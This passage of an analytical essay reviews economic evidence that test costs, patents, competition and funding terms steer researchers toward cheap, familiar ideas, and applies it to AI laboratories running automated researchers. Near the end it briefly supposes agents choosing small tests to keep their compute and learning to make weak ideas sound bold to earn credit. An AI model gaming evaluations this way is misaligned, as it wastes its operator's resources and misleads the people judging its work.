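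Hoelzemann and colleagues present the eight-year difference as an example of the streetlight effect, but better tools may explain part of it. According to Maher's *The Race to Find the Tangier Disease Gene*, researchers got close to finding the gene when new genetic methods became available in the late 1990s, and a 1998 study narrowed the search to one region of a chromosome. Even if researchers had ignored APOA1, they might have had to wait for those methods.

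For a broader test, the economists used DisGeNET, a database that links publications to the genes and diseases they cover. It scores each gene–disease pair by the strength of the evidence connecting them. The economists called a gene low-value for a disease if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium-value between the 60th and 90th, and high-value, or a breakthrough, above the 90th. They took the best gene that scientists had found for each disease by 2000 and looked at what happened up to 2019.

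The abstract reports that diseases with a medium-value early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to produce a breakthrough than diseases with only low-value leads. The introduction reports an average delay of 2.8 years. The main tables show smaller effects, of 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes, with 3,864 diseases in the introduction and 5,519 in the data section.

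An appendix table probably explains both differences. It shows the analysis repeated with higher and lower minimum numbers of publications per disease.

| Diseases included | Diseases analysed | Change in chance of a breakthrough | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 publications | 5,641 | −4 points (not significant) | 0.9 years |
| At least 10 (main tables) | 4,760 | −10.5 points | 1.7 years |
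| More than 15 | 4,149 | −12 points | 2.1 years |
| More than 25 | 3,355 | −16 points | 2.8 years |

The figures in the abstract and introduction match the strictest limit. The sample sizes fit too, since the main analysis uses 86% of the 5,519 diseases and the strictest one would use 87% of 3,864. The introduction therefore seems to describe a smaller set of better-studied diseases than the main tables do. Those tables are the better guide to the effect across the whole sample, but their estimate falls to about 2 points and is no longer statistically significant if a breakthrough has to score above the 95th percentile or if the early period ends in 1995.

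The delay is not separate evidence either. The paper's averages imply that a disease with no breakthrough by 2019 counts as having waited 39 years, so fewer breakthroughs automatically mean a longer average delay. Among diseases that did have a breakthrough, a medium-value lead added only about 0.7 years to the delay, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But that comparison leaves out diseases without a breakthrough, where a misleading lead may have done the most harm.

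The evidence that researchers narrowed their search is stronger. In the years after a disease's first medium-value discovery, the number of new genes per publication fell by about 24% of its average. It also fell among diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where scientists had more reason to think there was something to find.

*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) cites a 2015 study of millions of biomedical papers and patents, which found that concentrating on popular topics was efficient when a field was young. In mature fields it led to crowding, partly because scientists did not publish their failures and others repeated them. Even then, a popular drug or biological mechanism was more likely to be useful in a new setting than a neglected one. A neglected idea can therefore be worth testing even if it is less promising than a popular one, because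 everyone else would learn from the result.

### Mouse genes and the cost of a test

Diseases with medium-value leads may differ from other diseases in ways that also make breakthroughs less likely. To get around this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the early leads but should affect later success only through them. They based it on the genes that humans share with mice.

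Many human genes have a counterpart in mice, so scientists can study them in laboratory mice at lower cost and with fewer ethical restrictions than in people. Genes with a mouse counterpart appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier than other genes in the same group, and were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000. This finding is the study's closest link to the claim about AI, because scientists started with the genes that were cheaper to test.

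Other research supports the link. In *Scientists Play Favorites with Studying Human Genes. Here's Why*, Charuchandra describes a study which found that biomedical researchers had concentrated on about 2,000 of roughly 20,000 human genes, and that genes that are easier to experiment with had received more attention. But the cost of testing can't explain all of the neglect. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays* finds that much of it happens between running experiments that cover very many genes at once and reporting their results, when scientists have already paid for the test.

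The economists' instrument was the share of a disease's candidate genes that were medium-value, counting only genes with mouse counterparts. It was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. This share does not measure how cheap a disease is to study. Scientists try genes with mouse counterparts early because they are convenient, so if many of them happen to be medium-value for a disease, scientists are more likely to find a medium-value lead first. When the share was 10 percentage points higher, the best early lead was about 7 percentage points more likely to be medium-value.

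Using only this source of variation, the economists estimate that a medium-value lead made a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and added 15.9 years to the delay. Those estimates are many times larger than the ones in the main analysis, and there is good reason to distrust them, because they compare diseases that had medium-value leads with all other diseases, including the many that had already had a breakthrough by 2000. This comparison would show a large gap even if medium-value leads did no harm.

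The instrument could also affect breakthroughs directly. A gene can't be both medium-value and high-value for the same disease, so a disease with many medium-value mouse genes has fewer genes left that could be high-value, and may have fewer breakthroughs to find. The DisGeNET score also counts evidence from mice and rats, and rises with the number of publications up to a limit, so later research affects which genes count as medium-value.

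The mouse evidence therefore supports the claim that scientists run cheap tests first much better than it supports any estimate of the harm this does. To measure that harm, the economists would have needed to compare diseases whose tests differed in cost but whose genes were equally promising.

### Competition as a remedy

In the model, competition makes researchers explore more. If only the first three researchers to choose a project could profit from it, the last two in the example would have to try something else, and the group's chance of finding a 15 would rise from zero to 36%.

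The laboratory game gave similar results. When only three players could profit from a mountain, showing a ruby no longer lowered earnings. It still lowered exploration by about 20 points and the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, though the drop in diamond finds was only borderline significant. When only one player could profit, showing a ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery. The rules practically guaranteed this, because there were five players and five mountains, and anyone who picked an occupied mountain got nothing. Each version involved only about 30 people.

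Competition of this kind can reduce a group's total earnings. If only one researcher can profit from each project, the group in the example explores everything but earns only about 41 over the two periods, compared with 60 when everyone takes the known project. Most members can't use what the group has discovered. Science can avoid some of this loss by crediting whoever is first and letting everyone use the knowledge. But the advantage of being first may be modest. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite the economists Hill and Stein, who found that follow-up projects received about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first. Stronger competition can also lower the quality of research, because scientists hurry to publish.

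*To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) tested the effect of protection for first finders in a treasure-hunting game. Protected players explored 9 percentage points more than those in the game's "singleton" condition, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The genetics data are also inconclusive. Among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, a medium-value early lead made a breakthrough about 17 percentage points less likely. Among the quarter with the most, the estimate was 4 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as in the first group. The estimated delay was nearly the same in both groups, at 2.5 and 2.3 years. Diseases that attract many scientists probably also differ in funding and in how common they are, so competition may not be the cause of any difference.

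The economists also propose that governments pay for research that covers a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project, which mapped all human genes. Broad maps help, but they haven't been enough to spread researchers' attention evenly. More than a decade after the project finished, 1% of genes still received 22% of all gene-related publications, according to research the economists cite.

### Known payoffs and cheap tests

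The main weakness of this evidence for AI research is that the researchers are drawn to payoffs rather than deterred by the resources a test needs. Every mountain in the game took the same effort to explore. A player avoided the hidden ones because she knew the value of the ruby, and all she gave up by exploring was earnings. An automated researcher could avoid an idea even without a good result in hand, simply because testing it would use too much of the available compute.

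The mouse genes suggest how test costs and early leads could be connected. A laboratory that runs small tests first will soon have reliable results for ideas that need little compute and none for ideas that need a lot. Some of the small tests will produce decent gains, which become the known medium-value option, and the laboratory may keep refining them when it should be testing something larger. The study doesn't test this whole sequence, because the game left out test costs and the genetics data don't separate the effect of test costs from that of early leads.

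### One laboratory directing all its agents

A company that controls all its automated researchers could avoid the free-riding problem. In the example, a director who wanted the highest group total would send one researcher to the known project and four to the unknown ones. The group would earn 20.4 in the first period and expect 56.6 in the second, for a total of about 77, compared with 60 when the researchers choose for themselves. Knowing about the medium project would never leave the director worse off, since she could ignore it.

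This objection is consistent with the paper. Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute the losses in their model to a conflict between individual and group interests, and they suggest studying whether control within organisations could prevent herding. If the objection holds for AI companies, their results provide little evidence about a single laboratory with one budget and one goal.

Central ownership is not enough, however, if the company scores its agents separately. An agent that gets credit only for its own results has the same incentives as a player in the game. It would choose a sure 6 over an unknown project worth 3.6 on average, even though the company would gain from the exploration. Human teams with separate budgets and targets can have the same problem. The company could instead reward each agent for the group's total. Exploring would then bring 9 in exchange for giving up 2.4. Rewards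 that tolerate failure might also help.

Alternatively, the company could keep some agents from seeing early results. In the example, a group that doesn't know which project is medium tries all five and earns the same 77 as a group with a perfect director. Hoelzemann and colleagues similarly praise "skunkworks", separate teams in companies that deliberately limit the spread of early research results.

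Sharing results does not guarantee a broad search. *Agora* (2026) describes an automated research project whose participants recorded their work in a common history that grew to 1,703 entries. Most follow-up work went to a single line of development, and the side branches were short and soon abandoned. The first three improvements produced 93% of the total gain. This is evidence of crowding, but not necessarily of free-riding or harm. Several families of methods levelled off near the same score, so there may have been little left to find.

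Even a director with complete control could neglect exploration out of impatience, if she cared only about the next result. In the first period of the example, sending everyone to the known project earns 30, while sending four researchers to the unknown ones earns 20.4.

The free-riding problem could recur between rival companies, since each would benefit from discoveries that others had paid for. But a company would hold back only if a test cost more than the company itself would gain. A company with five agents, in the position of the group in the example, would gain 9 from the first exploration at a cost of 2.4, so it would explore whatever its rivals did not. Experiments near frontier scale are the most likely to cost more than one company would gain, and a company might reasonably leave such a test to a competitor if it expected to learn the result soon afterwards. Secrecy would weaken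 this incentive to wait, but several companies might then pay for the same expensive test.

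## Cancer drugs with long and short trials

The genetics study could not separate the cost of a test from the promise of the idea. Cancer research comes closer to separating them, because the length of a drug trial depends heavily on how long the patients are likely to live. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used this fact in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* to ask whether companies neglect drugs that take a long time to prove effective.

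Before a company can sell a cancer drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants evidence that patients live longer with it. The trial therefore has to run until survival differs measurably between patients who got the drug and those who did not. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much the length of a trial can vary. One enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, a stage at which about 20% of patients survive for five years. It followed them for a median of 13 months and took 3 years. The other enrolled patients with early-stage cancer, a stage at which about 80% survive for five years. It followed them for a median of 9 years and took 18 years. A company paid for the first trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

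A drug's patent term runs during its trial. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies apply for one when they discover a compound, because a rival could patent it first if they waited. If the trial took 18 years, the company would have about two years of protected sales.

### Three reasons to avoid a long trial

A company might avoid a drug that needs a long trial for any of three reasons. The first is that patients wait longer for any benefit, which would matter even to a government that cared only about the public. The second is that managers value future profits less than society values future benefits. The third is that patent rules leave the company fewer years in which to profit from the drug.

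Budish and colleagues' model combines all three:

Society's years of benefit = p × δ^t / (1 − δ)

Company's years of protected sales = p × [(ηδ)^t − (ηδ)^T] / (1 − ηδ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the number of years from invention to sale, and T is the length of the patent. Each year of delay multiplies the drug's value to society by δ, which is below 1 because later benefits count for less and a better drug may appear. η measures the company's extra impatience, and equals 1 if the company is no more impatient than society.

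Suppose δ is 0.95 and the patent lasts 20 years. The table shows how much value a drug loses if it takes 18 years to reach patients instead of 3.

| What counts in the decision | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| True cost only | 54% |
| True cost and impatience (η = 0.95) | 79% |
| True cost and the patent clock | 92% |
| All three | 95% |

The 54% loss is reasonable, but any further loss biases the company against slow drugs. Lost patent time causes a larger loss than impatience in this example, but only because of the numbers chosen. Budish and colleagues could not measure which matters more in practice.

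### Where the trials went

The economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

| Type of research | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer (it has come back) | Poor, but not recorded | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer (it has spread far) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional cancer (it has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
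| Localised cancer | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Does not apply | 523 |

Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage hardly changed the pattern. The economists also divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. A group whose five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. They found a similar relation when they compared stages of the same cancer and when they left out metastatic cancers.

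*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the idea that companies avoid cancers with long survival. It found that company-sponsored trials in the least developed countries were mainly for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, several of which have high survival. But these cancers are also very common, so the size of the market could explain the choice even if companies disliked long trials.

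The American pattern has other possible explanations. There might be fewer promising drugs for early-stage cancers, or less demand for new ones. To test these explanations, the economists needed cancers with long survival but short trials.

### When doctors can measure success early

Blood cancers provided such cases. Doctors can see whether a leukaemia drug is working from blood cell counts and bone marrow samples, and the FDA accepts these early measurements, called surrogate endpoints, in place of survival. In a sample of 39 drug approvals, the FDA relied on surrogate endpoints in 92% of the approvals for blood cancers and 53% of the others.

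At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, or roughly 60–80% more after adjusting for market size. Among other cancers, groups with survival rates 10 percentage points higher had about 11% fewer trials, but among blood cancers they had about 12% more. From this comparison, the economists estimated that shortening the wait by a year increases research by 7–23%.

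If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials than other cancers even among patients with very short life expectancy, for whom a surrogate saves little time. The economists found no clear difference there. The slower blood cancers in particular may still be easier to treat. Blood cancers with longer survival had more trials, which hints at another influence, since removing the delay should only have flattened the relation between survival and the number of trials.

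Surrogates make trials smaller and cheaper as well as shorter, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time either. The blood cancers show that researchers take up ideas that were expensive to test once testing becomes easier, but they do not show whether the saving in time or in money mattered more.

Drugs that prevent cancer fit the same pattern. All six that the FDA had approved relied on either a surrogate or mainly public funding for their trials. Trials of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, measured infection with the virus that causes the disease, so researchers did not have to wait for cancers to appear.

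### How much of the avoidance was good sense

Public funders do not depend on patent profits, so Budish and colleagues compared their choices with those of companies. Where survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. The few exceptions probably had typos in their dates.

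The companies' response to trial length was about 50% larger than the public funders' response. The economists give 35% because they divided the gap by the private figure instead of the public one. If public funders responded only to the real drawbacks of waiting, about two thirds of the companies' avoidance of slow trials was justified and one third was bias.

That division is uncertain. Public funders may be impatient too, in which case less of the avoidance was sensible. They may also choose slow trials to make up for companies' neglect, which would make the bias look larger than it is. Many public trials test new uses for existing drugs, so companies' earlier choices limit what public funders can study. The registry listed no sponsor for about half the trials.

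The study's best-known figure, 890,000 lost years of life, is a separate estimate based on how five-year survival for each type of cancer changed between 1973 and 2003. Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, especially among cancers whose patients already lived fairly long. If the other cancers had followed the blood-cancer trend, their five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. The economists converted this into 1.07 extra years of life per patient and applied the method to all Americans diagnosed with those cancers in 2003 to get the total.

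At $100,000 per year of life, the loss for that one group of patients is $89 billion (95% confidence interval: $7 billion to $172 billion). The calculation assumes that surrogates caused the whole difference in improvement and that equally good surrogates could have existed for the other cancers. It also includes the benefit of getting drugs sooner, which patients would have had even if companies had made perfect choices. The figure is therefore an estimate of the loss from long delays, only part of which comes from biased choices.

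### Surrogates that work and surrogates that mislead

A valid surrogate can make a drug faster and less expensive to test. In the worked example without impatience, cutting the wait from 18 years to 3 roughly doubles the drug's value to society and makes it about 13 times as valuable to the company. Heart disease is a real example. The Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that ran for decades, found that high blood pressure and high LDL ("bad") cholesterol were major risk factors. Later trials helped to confirm both as surrogates, and companies could then test heart drugs without waiting for deaths or heart attacks. Budish and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that drugs such as statins would have reached the market as heart disease treatments without these surrogates.

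A bad surrogate can attract just as much research without helping patients. The BELLINI trial tested the drug venetoclax in 291 people with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. All received a standard treatment, and two thirds also received venetoclax, while the rest received a placebo. *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Patients with Multiple Myeloma* reports that typical patients on venetoclax went 23.2 months before their disease got worse or they died, compared with 11.4 months on placebo. *Review of Venetoclax in CLL, AML and Multiple Myeloma* reports that a sensitive marrow test found no remaining cancer in 13% of the venetoclax group and 1% of the placebo group. Yet after a median follow-up of 28.6 months, 33% of the venetoclax group had died, compared with 25% of the placebo group.

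Both early measurements were misleading for the group as a whole, though perhaps not for every patient. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients* reports a later analysis that traced most of the deaths on venetoclax to infections, mainly in patients whose tumours lacked a particular genetic change. In patients who had the change, venetoclax delayed the disease for much longer.

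A surrogate can also be reliable for one disease and not for another. The time before a cancer gets worse predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). *Surrogate endpoints for oncology drug approvals* (Brooks, Campone and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of 54 cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012. The FDA had based two thirds of them on surrogates, and after a median of 4.4 years, studies had shown longer survival for only 14% of those. Some of the other drugs may also have lengthened survival without anyone having shown it yet.

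Regulators have nevertheless continued to accept new surrogates. The FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), a draft published in January, would let companies seek early approval for myeloma drugs using the same kind of marrow test that gave misleading results in BELLINI. Newly diagnosed patients now typically live for 7 to 10 years, so survival results take a long time. An older surrogate, the share of patients who respond to treatment, has become less useful because more than 90% of newly diagnosed patients now respond, and a trial might need an impossibly large number of patients to detect a further improvement. The FDA prefers randomised trials that continue after the early result, and it wants companies to track survival even when it is not a main goal. RAPS reports that some commenters asked the agency to extend the draft to other blood cancers.

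Validating a surrogate is slow because researchers have to compare it with the final outcome across many trials. A project to validate bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis began in 2013, and the FDA accepted the surrogate only in December 2025, although trials had recorded bone density for decades. The Institute for Progress explains that companies have little reason to pay for this validation because their competitors could use the result too.

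Budish and colleagues also considered subsidies for slow research and a patent clock that starts when a drug goes on sale. A 1984 US law already restores part of the lost patent life, giving some drugs an extra half-year for each year in trials, up to five extra years. But starting the clock later would address only the lost patent life, and an impatient company would still undervalue drugs with long trials.

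### The same causes in an AI laboratory

Waiting has real drawbacks for any AI laboratory, because a long experiment delays whatever the laboratory could build on the result, and a newer method may make the result useless before it arrives. Impatience could also bias laboratories against long experiments, for instance if managers need results to show investors. AI laboratories have no comparable patent term that runs down during an experiment, so if patents caused most of the bias that the cancer study found, the study is weaker evidence about AI laboratories.

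A race between laboratories could have a similar effect, depending on when the lead starts to run out. Suppose a laboratory expects its rivals to find the same method in 12 months, whatever it does. A one-month test would leave it 11 months ahead and a ten-month test only two, so the race discourages long tests just as a patent that starts at invention does. But if rivals can only copy the method once it is in use, and need six months to do so, the laboratory gets a six-month lead after either test, and the race adds no bias against the longer one. Budish and colleagues left research races out of their model, so their data cannot show which situation is more common.

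AI researchers also use surrogates, such as small training runs that stand in for large ones. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments would gain a lot from learning which small tests to trust, and it could keep that knowledge from its rivals, so it has more reason than a drug company to pay for validation. But it would have to run some of the large experiments to the end, including a few whose small versions had looked poor. Otherwise it could discover which ideas do well only in small tests, but it would never find the good ideas that do badly in them.

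## Scientists funded for longer and allowed to fail

University scientists don't depend on patents, but a slow or risky project may outlast the grant that pays for it. If this makes them cautious, longer and more forgiving funding should make them bolder. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for this effect among American life scientists. They compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, with similar scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research.

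| | HHMI appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years | About 3 years at the time |
| What the money supports | The scientist, who may change direction | A project that the scientist described in advance |
| First review | Fairly lenient | As strict as later reviews |
| If the funder refuses renewal | Two more years of shrinking support | Support ends |

HHMI selects people who already look outstanding, so the economists compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won competitive prizes early in their careers, rather than with average NIH grantees. They gave most weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI group. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that a scientist who had always published a lot did not count as a success for HHMI.

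HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, which the economists defined as papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. The keywords on their papers suggested that they had moved into newer topics and further from their own earlier work.

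The number of papers that flopped rose about as much as total output did, so their share barely changed (1.35 / 1.39 = 0.97), while the share that reached the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96 / 1.39). These ratios are rough because they combine separate estimates, but they suggest that the change of topics is better evidence of exploration than the extra flops, which Azoulay and colleagues read as a sign of bolder research. Projects that failed so badly that nobody published them do not appear in the data.

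### Talent, money and prestige

HHMI may have been good at spotting people whose best work was about to come. Its selectors could learn things about a candidate that a publication record doesn't show, and weighting the prize winners can't correct for that. The economists replied that rising stars should have had fewer flops, but HHMI's scientists had more. That reply is weak if the share of flops stayed the same.

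HHMI's prestige might lead scientists to cite its investigators' papers more, regardless of quality. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by following citations to papers that HHMI investigators had published before their appointments. The appointment could not have improved those papers, and citations to them rose only slightly and for a short time. Citations due to prestige are therefore unlikely to explain a near doubling in the number of most-cited papers on their own, though prestige may also have brought the investigators better students and collaborators.

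Citations are an imperfect measure of breakthroughs. Work tends to be cited more if it is in a large field or if other scientists can use it soon. A discovery that opens up a neglected subject may collect few citations for years, so the comparison could understate the benefit of patient funding as easily as overstate it.

The most serious objection to using the study to support the claim about AI is that HHMI gave its investigators generous budgets along with more time and freedom. They could also hold NIH grants. The study measures the combined effect of all these, so it can't show whether the same money would have produced more discoveries on a longer schedule. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need to know that.

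### Why pay for early success favours the known method

The theory behind the comparison comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). Its model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. For example, a scientist might have a known method that works half the time and a new method that has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. If she tries the new method first and it fails, she can return to the known one in the second period.

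Using the known method in both periods brings 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success on average. Starting with the new method brings 0.35 in the first period. In the second, it brings 0.35 from cases where the method is sound and 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 from cases where it fails and she returns to the known method. The total is 1.025, so trying the new method first is slightly better for her employer. Whether it is better for her depends on how she is rewarded.

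| One unit of reward for each success | Known method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| In the first period only | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| In either period | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| In either period, with dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| In the second period only | 0.50 | 0.675 |

If every success paid the same, the scientist would expect only 0.025 units more reward from the new method. She would keep to the known one if she minded the new method's extra effort by more than that. Manso's model includes this kind of dislike. Without it, the employer and the scientist would want the same thing and would need no special contract.

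A longer grant strengthens the case for exploring because the scientist has more time to use what she learns. Over ten periods, the known method brings 5 successes on average, while trying the new one first brings about 6.4. The new method needs only a 9% chance of being sound to be worth trying, compared with 33% over two periods.

Manso also assumed that the employer sees only successes and failures, not which method the scientist chose. The best contract therefore rewards the results that most strongly suggest she tried the new method. Early success is more likely with the known method, so the contract pays nothing for it. In the example, starting with the new method makes two successes in a row 1.4 times as likely and an early failure 1.3 times as likely, so the employer should reward two successes. If early failure were the stronger sign, a bonus for it could be the cheapest incentive.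 But that bonus might tempt her to do nothing, so the employer would also have to offer a large reward for later success.

Such a contract works only if the scientist believes the later reward will come. Manso showed that a series of short contracts cannot do as well, and cannot produce exploration at all when the new method takes enough extra effort. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also gives the scientist a reason to choose whatever is least likely to fail soon.

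### The lemonade stand experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, recipe and lemonade colour. In a letter to players, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and admitted that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was near a school, but only for players who also changed the recipe and price a great deal.

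| How players earned money | Rounds away from the business district, first half | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with dismissal for low early profits | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and compensation | 59% | 65% |

Players who earned nothing from the first ten rounds explored the most and were twice as likely to finish at the school as those who shared in profits throughout. They made an average profit of 111 per round, compared with 96, even though they took home less. The threat of dismissal removed nearly all of the benefit. Compensating dismissed players restored part of it, but that result is less certain because the last column leaves out players who lost their stands, 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and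 Manso included everyone by using positions at the halfway point, the advantage of compensation was no longer statistically clear.

Removing the penalty for failure was not enough to make people explore well. People on a fixed wage lost no pay by exploring, but they searched less systematically than those whose pay depended on the second half, and fewer of them found the school. Only 55% of the fixed-wage group kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the other group.

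The experiment shows that the timing of rewards can change how much people explore. It can't show how often exploring is worthwhile, because the economists put the best location outside the business district. As in the gem-hunting game, trying something new took no longer than staying put, and profits in the first half were similar under all three basic pay schemes. Huang (2025) and two colleagues registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed it as under way in March 2026.

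### Whether extra citations repay the risk

Most scientists have neither an HHMI appointment nor a contract of the kind that Manso designed. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) examined how often scientists ordinarily take risks and what they gain. They used 6.5 million summaries of biomedical papers, each of which librarians had labelled with at least two chemicals. They recorded a link between two chemicals if both were labels on the same summary. They then sorted the links that appeared from 1983 to 2008 by how new they were.

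The researchers also sorted whole papers by the same rule and averaged their citations for 1983 to 2002.

| Strategy | Share of links | Average citations per paper | Success rate needed to match repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known link | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| Link two known chemicals for the first time | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% of the rate for repeats |
| Introduce a new chemical | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% of the rate for repeats |

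The last column divides the citations for repeating by those for each riskier strategy. If 80% of projects on known links led to a paper, a project on a new link would need a 61% chance of doing so to match their expected citations, and a project on a new chemical would need 52%. Foster and colleagues thought the real chances were probably lower, in which case the extra citations do not make up for the risk. But their data contained only published papers, so this conclusion rests on a plausible judgement about how often bold projects fail. The calculation also treats every project as equally long and expensive. If new chemicals take longer to study, projects on them would need a higher chance of success than calculated here, which would strengthen the case for caution.

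The share of work on new links stayed about the same from 1983 to 2008, even though the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. Many of the unexplored links were surely not worth studying, so this only suggests that scientists missed good ideas.

Scientists still took more risks than average citations would justify. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and links more often than other scientists did, and the most-cited papers did so more often than other papers. Foster and colleagues think the hope of a rare, very large success explains the extra risk-taking. If they are right, an institution that wants bold work has to reward exceptional results much more than ordinary ones, because rewards proportional to average success would favour repetition.

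These strategies differ in novelty, not directly in the cost of a test. A familiar chemical may be more expensive to test than an unfamiliar one if it needs a long clinical trial and the other needs only a quick assay. The study is therefore evidence about how scientists respond to the risk of failure, which is only one reason to avoid an idea that is expensive to test.

### Recent evidence on longer grants

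Later research gives less support to the idea that longer grants alone make scientists bolder. In a survey that Nature reported in 2024, Myers and Tham asked a representative sample of professors how they would use hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones, so job security and grant length seem to reinforce each other. Longer grants and larger grants both reduced professors' emphasis on speed, though all these effects, including the one on risk-taking, were small.

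The professors also valued a 1% increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in its length. Michael Lauer of the NIH, however, wrote in *In Research, Time is as Important as Money* that the agency's data suggested a grant's length predicted its results at least as well as its size did. Both could be right, since scientists may prefer money even where time would help their work more. Standard NIH grants had also become longer by then, and 80% of those awarded in 2015 ran for four or five years. A five-year term would no longer distinguish HHMI much, though its lenient first review still might.

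The small effects in the survey do not refute the HHMI comparison, because an imaginary grant has no real consequences and the survey varied grants' length and size without copying HHMI's forgiving renewals. But Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who seeks it more than how recipients then work, which strengthens the suspicion that much of HHMI's success came from selection.

The idea that reviews penalise risk has better support. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) covers more than 100,000 renewal decisions on NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. It measures risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. The NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates than safer ones by every measure, after adjustments for the scientist, the grant and the institution. The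 penalty was larger in newer fields and for less experienced scientists. Reviewers may have been right in some cases, since a risky project that has failed often leaves little to continue. Even so, scientists who knew these odds would have good reason to propose something safer.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024) used a mathematical model to explain why funders find it hard to remove this penalty. Funders can't directly observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky her project was. If they paid her the same whatever happened, she could work less and blame bad luck. So they reward results, which leads her to avoid projects that might not produce any.

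### Deadlines and penalties for automated researchers

A scientist who loses her grant may also lose her laboratory and her career, and she has only one career to risk. An automated researcher need not fear this, and a company that runs thousands of them can accept many failures for a few large gains. But the company could accidentally recreate the same pressure through when it judges its agents and what it does with those that fail.

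In the earlier example of two ideas, 100 units of compute was enough for either a hundred small tests with a 2% chance of success each or one large test with a 10% chance. Suppose the large test would now improve the software by 20% if it worked, instead of 5%. Its yield per unit of compute would be twice the small tests' yield, so the company would want it run first. But if the company took compute away from every agent that had no success to report, an agent would have an 87% chance of keeping its compute by running the small tests and only a 10% chance by running the large one. An agent that wanted to keep its compute would choose the small tests, and the company would have created a streetlight bias that compute scarcity alone does not explain.

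The timing of evaluations could have the same effect. If a large test needs ten weeks and the company ranks its agents every Friday, an agent that runs one will come last nine times before it has any results. The company could fix this by judging an agent only when its experiment ends, or it could reserve some compute for bold experiments. But judging later would also let an agent waste compute for longer.

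Unlike HHMI and the NIH, a company can record every experiment an agent runs and every line of code it writes, so it doesn't have to infer effort and risk from results alone. It could give an agent credit for a well-designed test of a promising idea even when the idea fails. Somebody would still have to judge which ideas had been promising, and an agent might learn to earn this credit by making weak ideas sound bold.

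Training could also lead automated researchers to favor quick tests, without any threat of dismissal. If developers train them mainly on tasks scored within minutes, the agents may keep choosing quick tests even when they have months. Longer deadlines would then change little, much as longer grants changed little for professors without tenure.

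## Machine-learning researchers with little compute

University researchers in machine learning have ideas and graduate students but few chips, while companies now account for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If scarce compute pushes people towards ideas that take little compute to test, the effect should show in what these researchers study.

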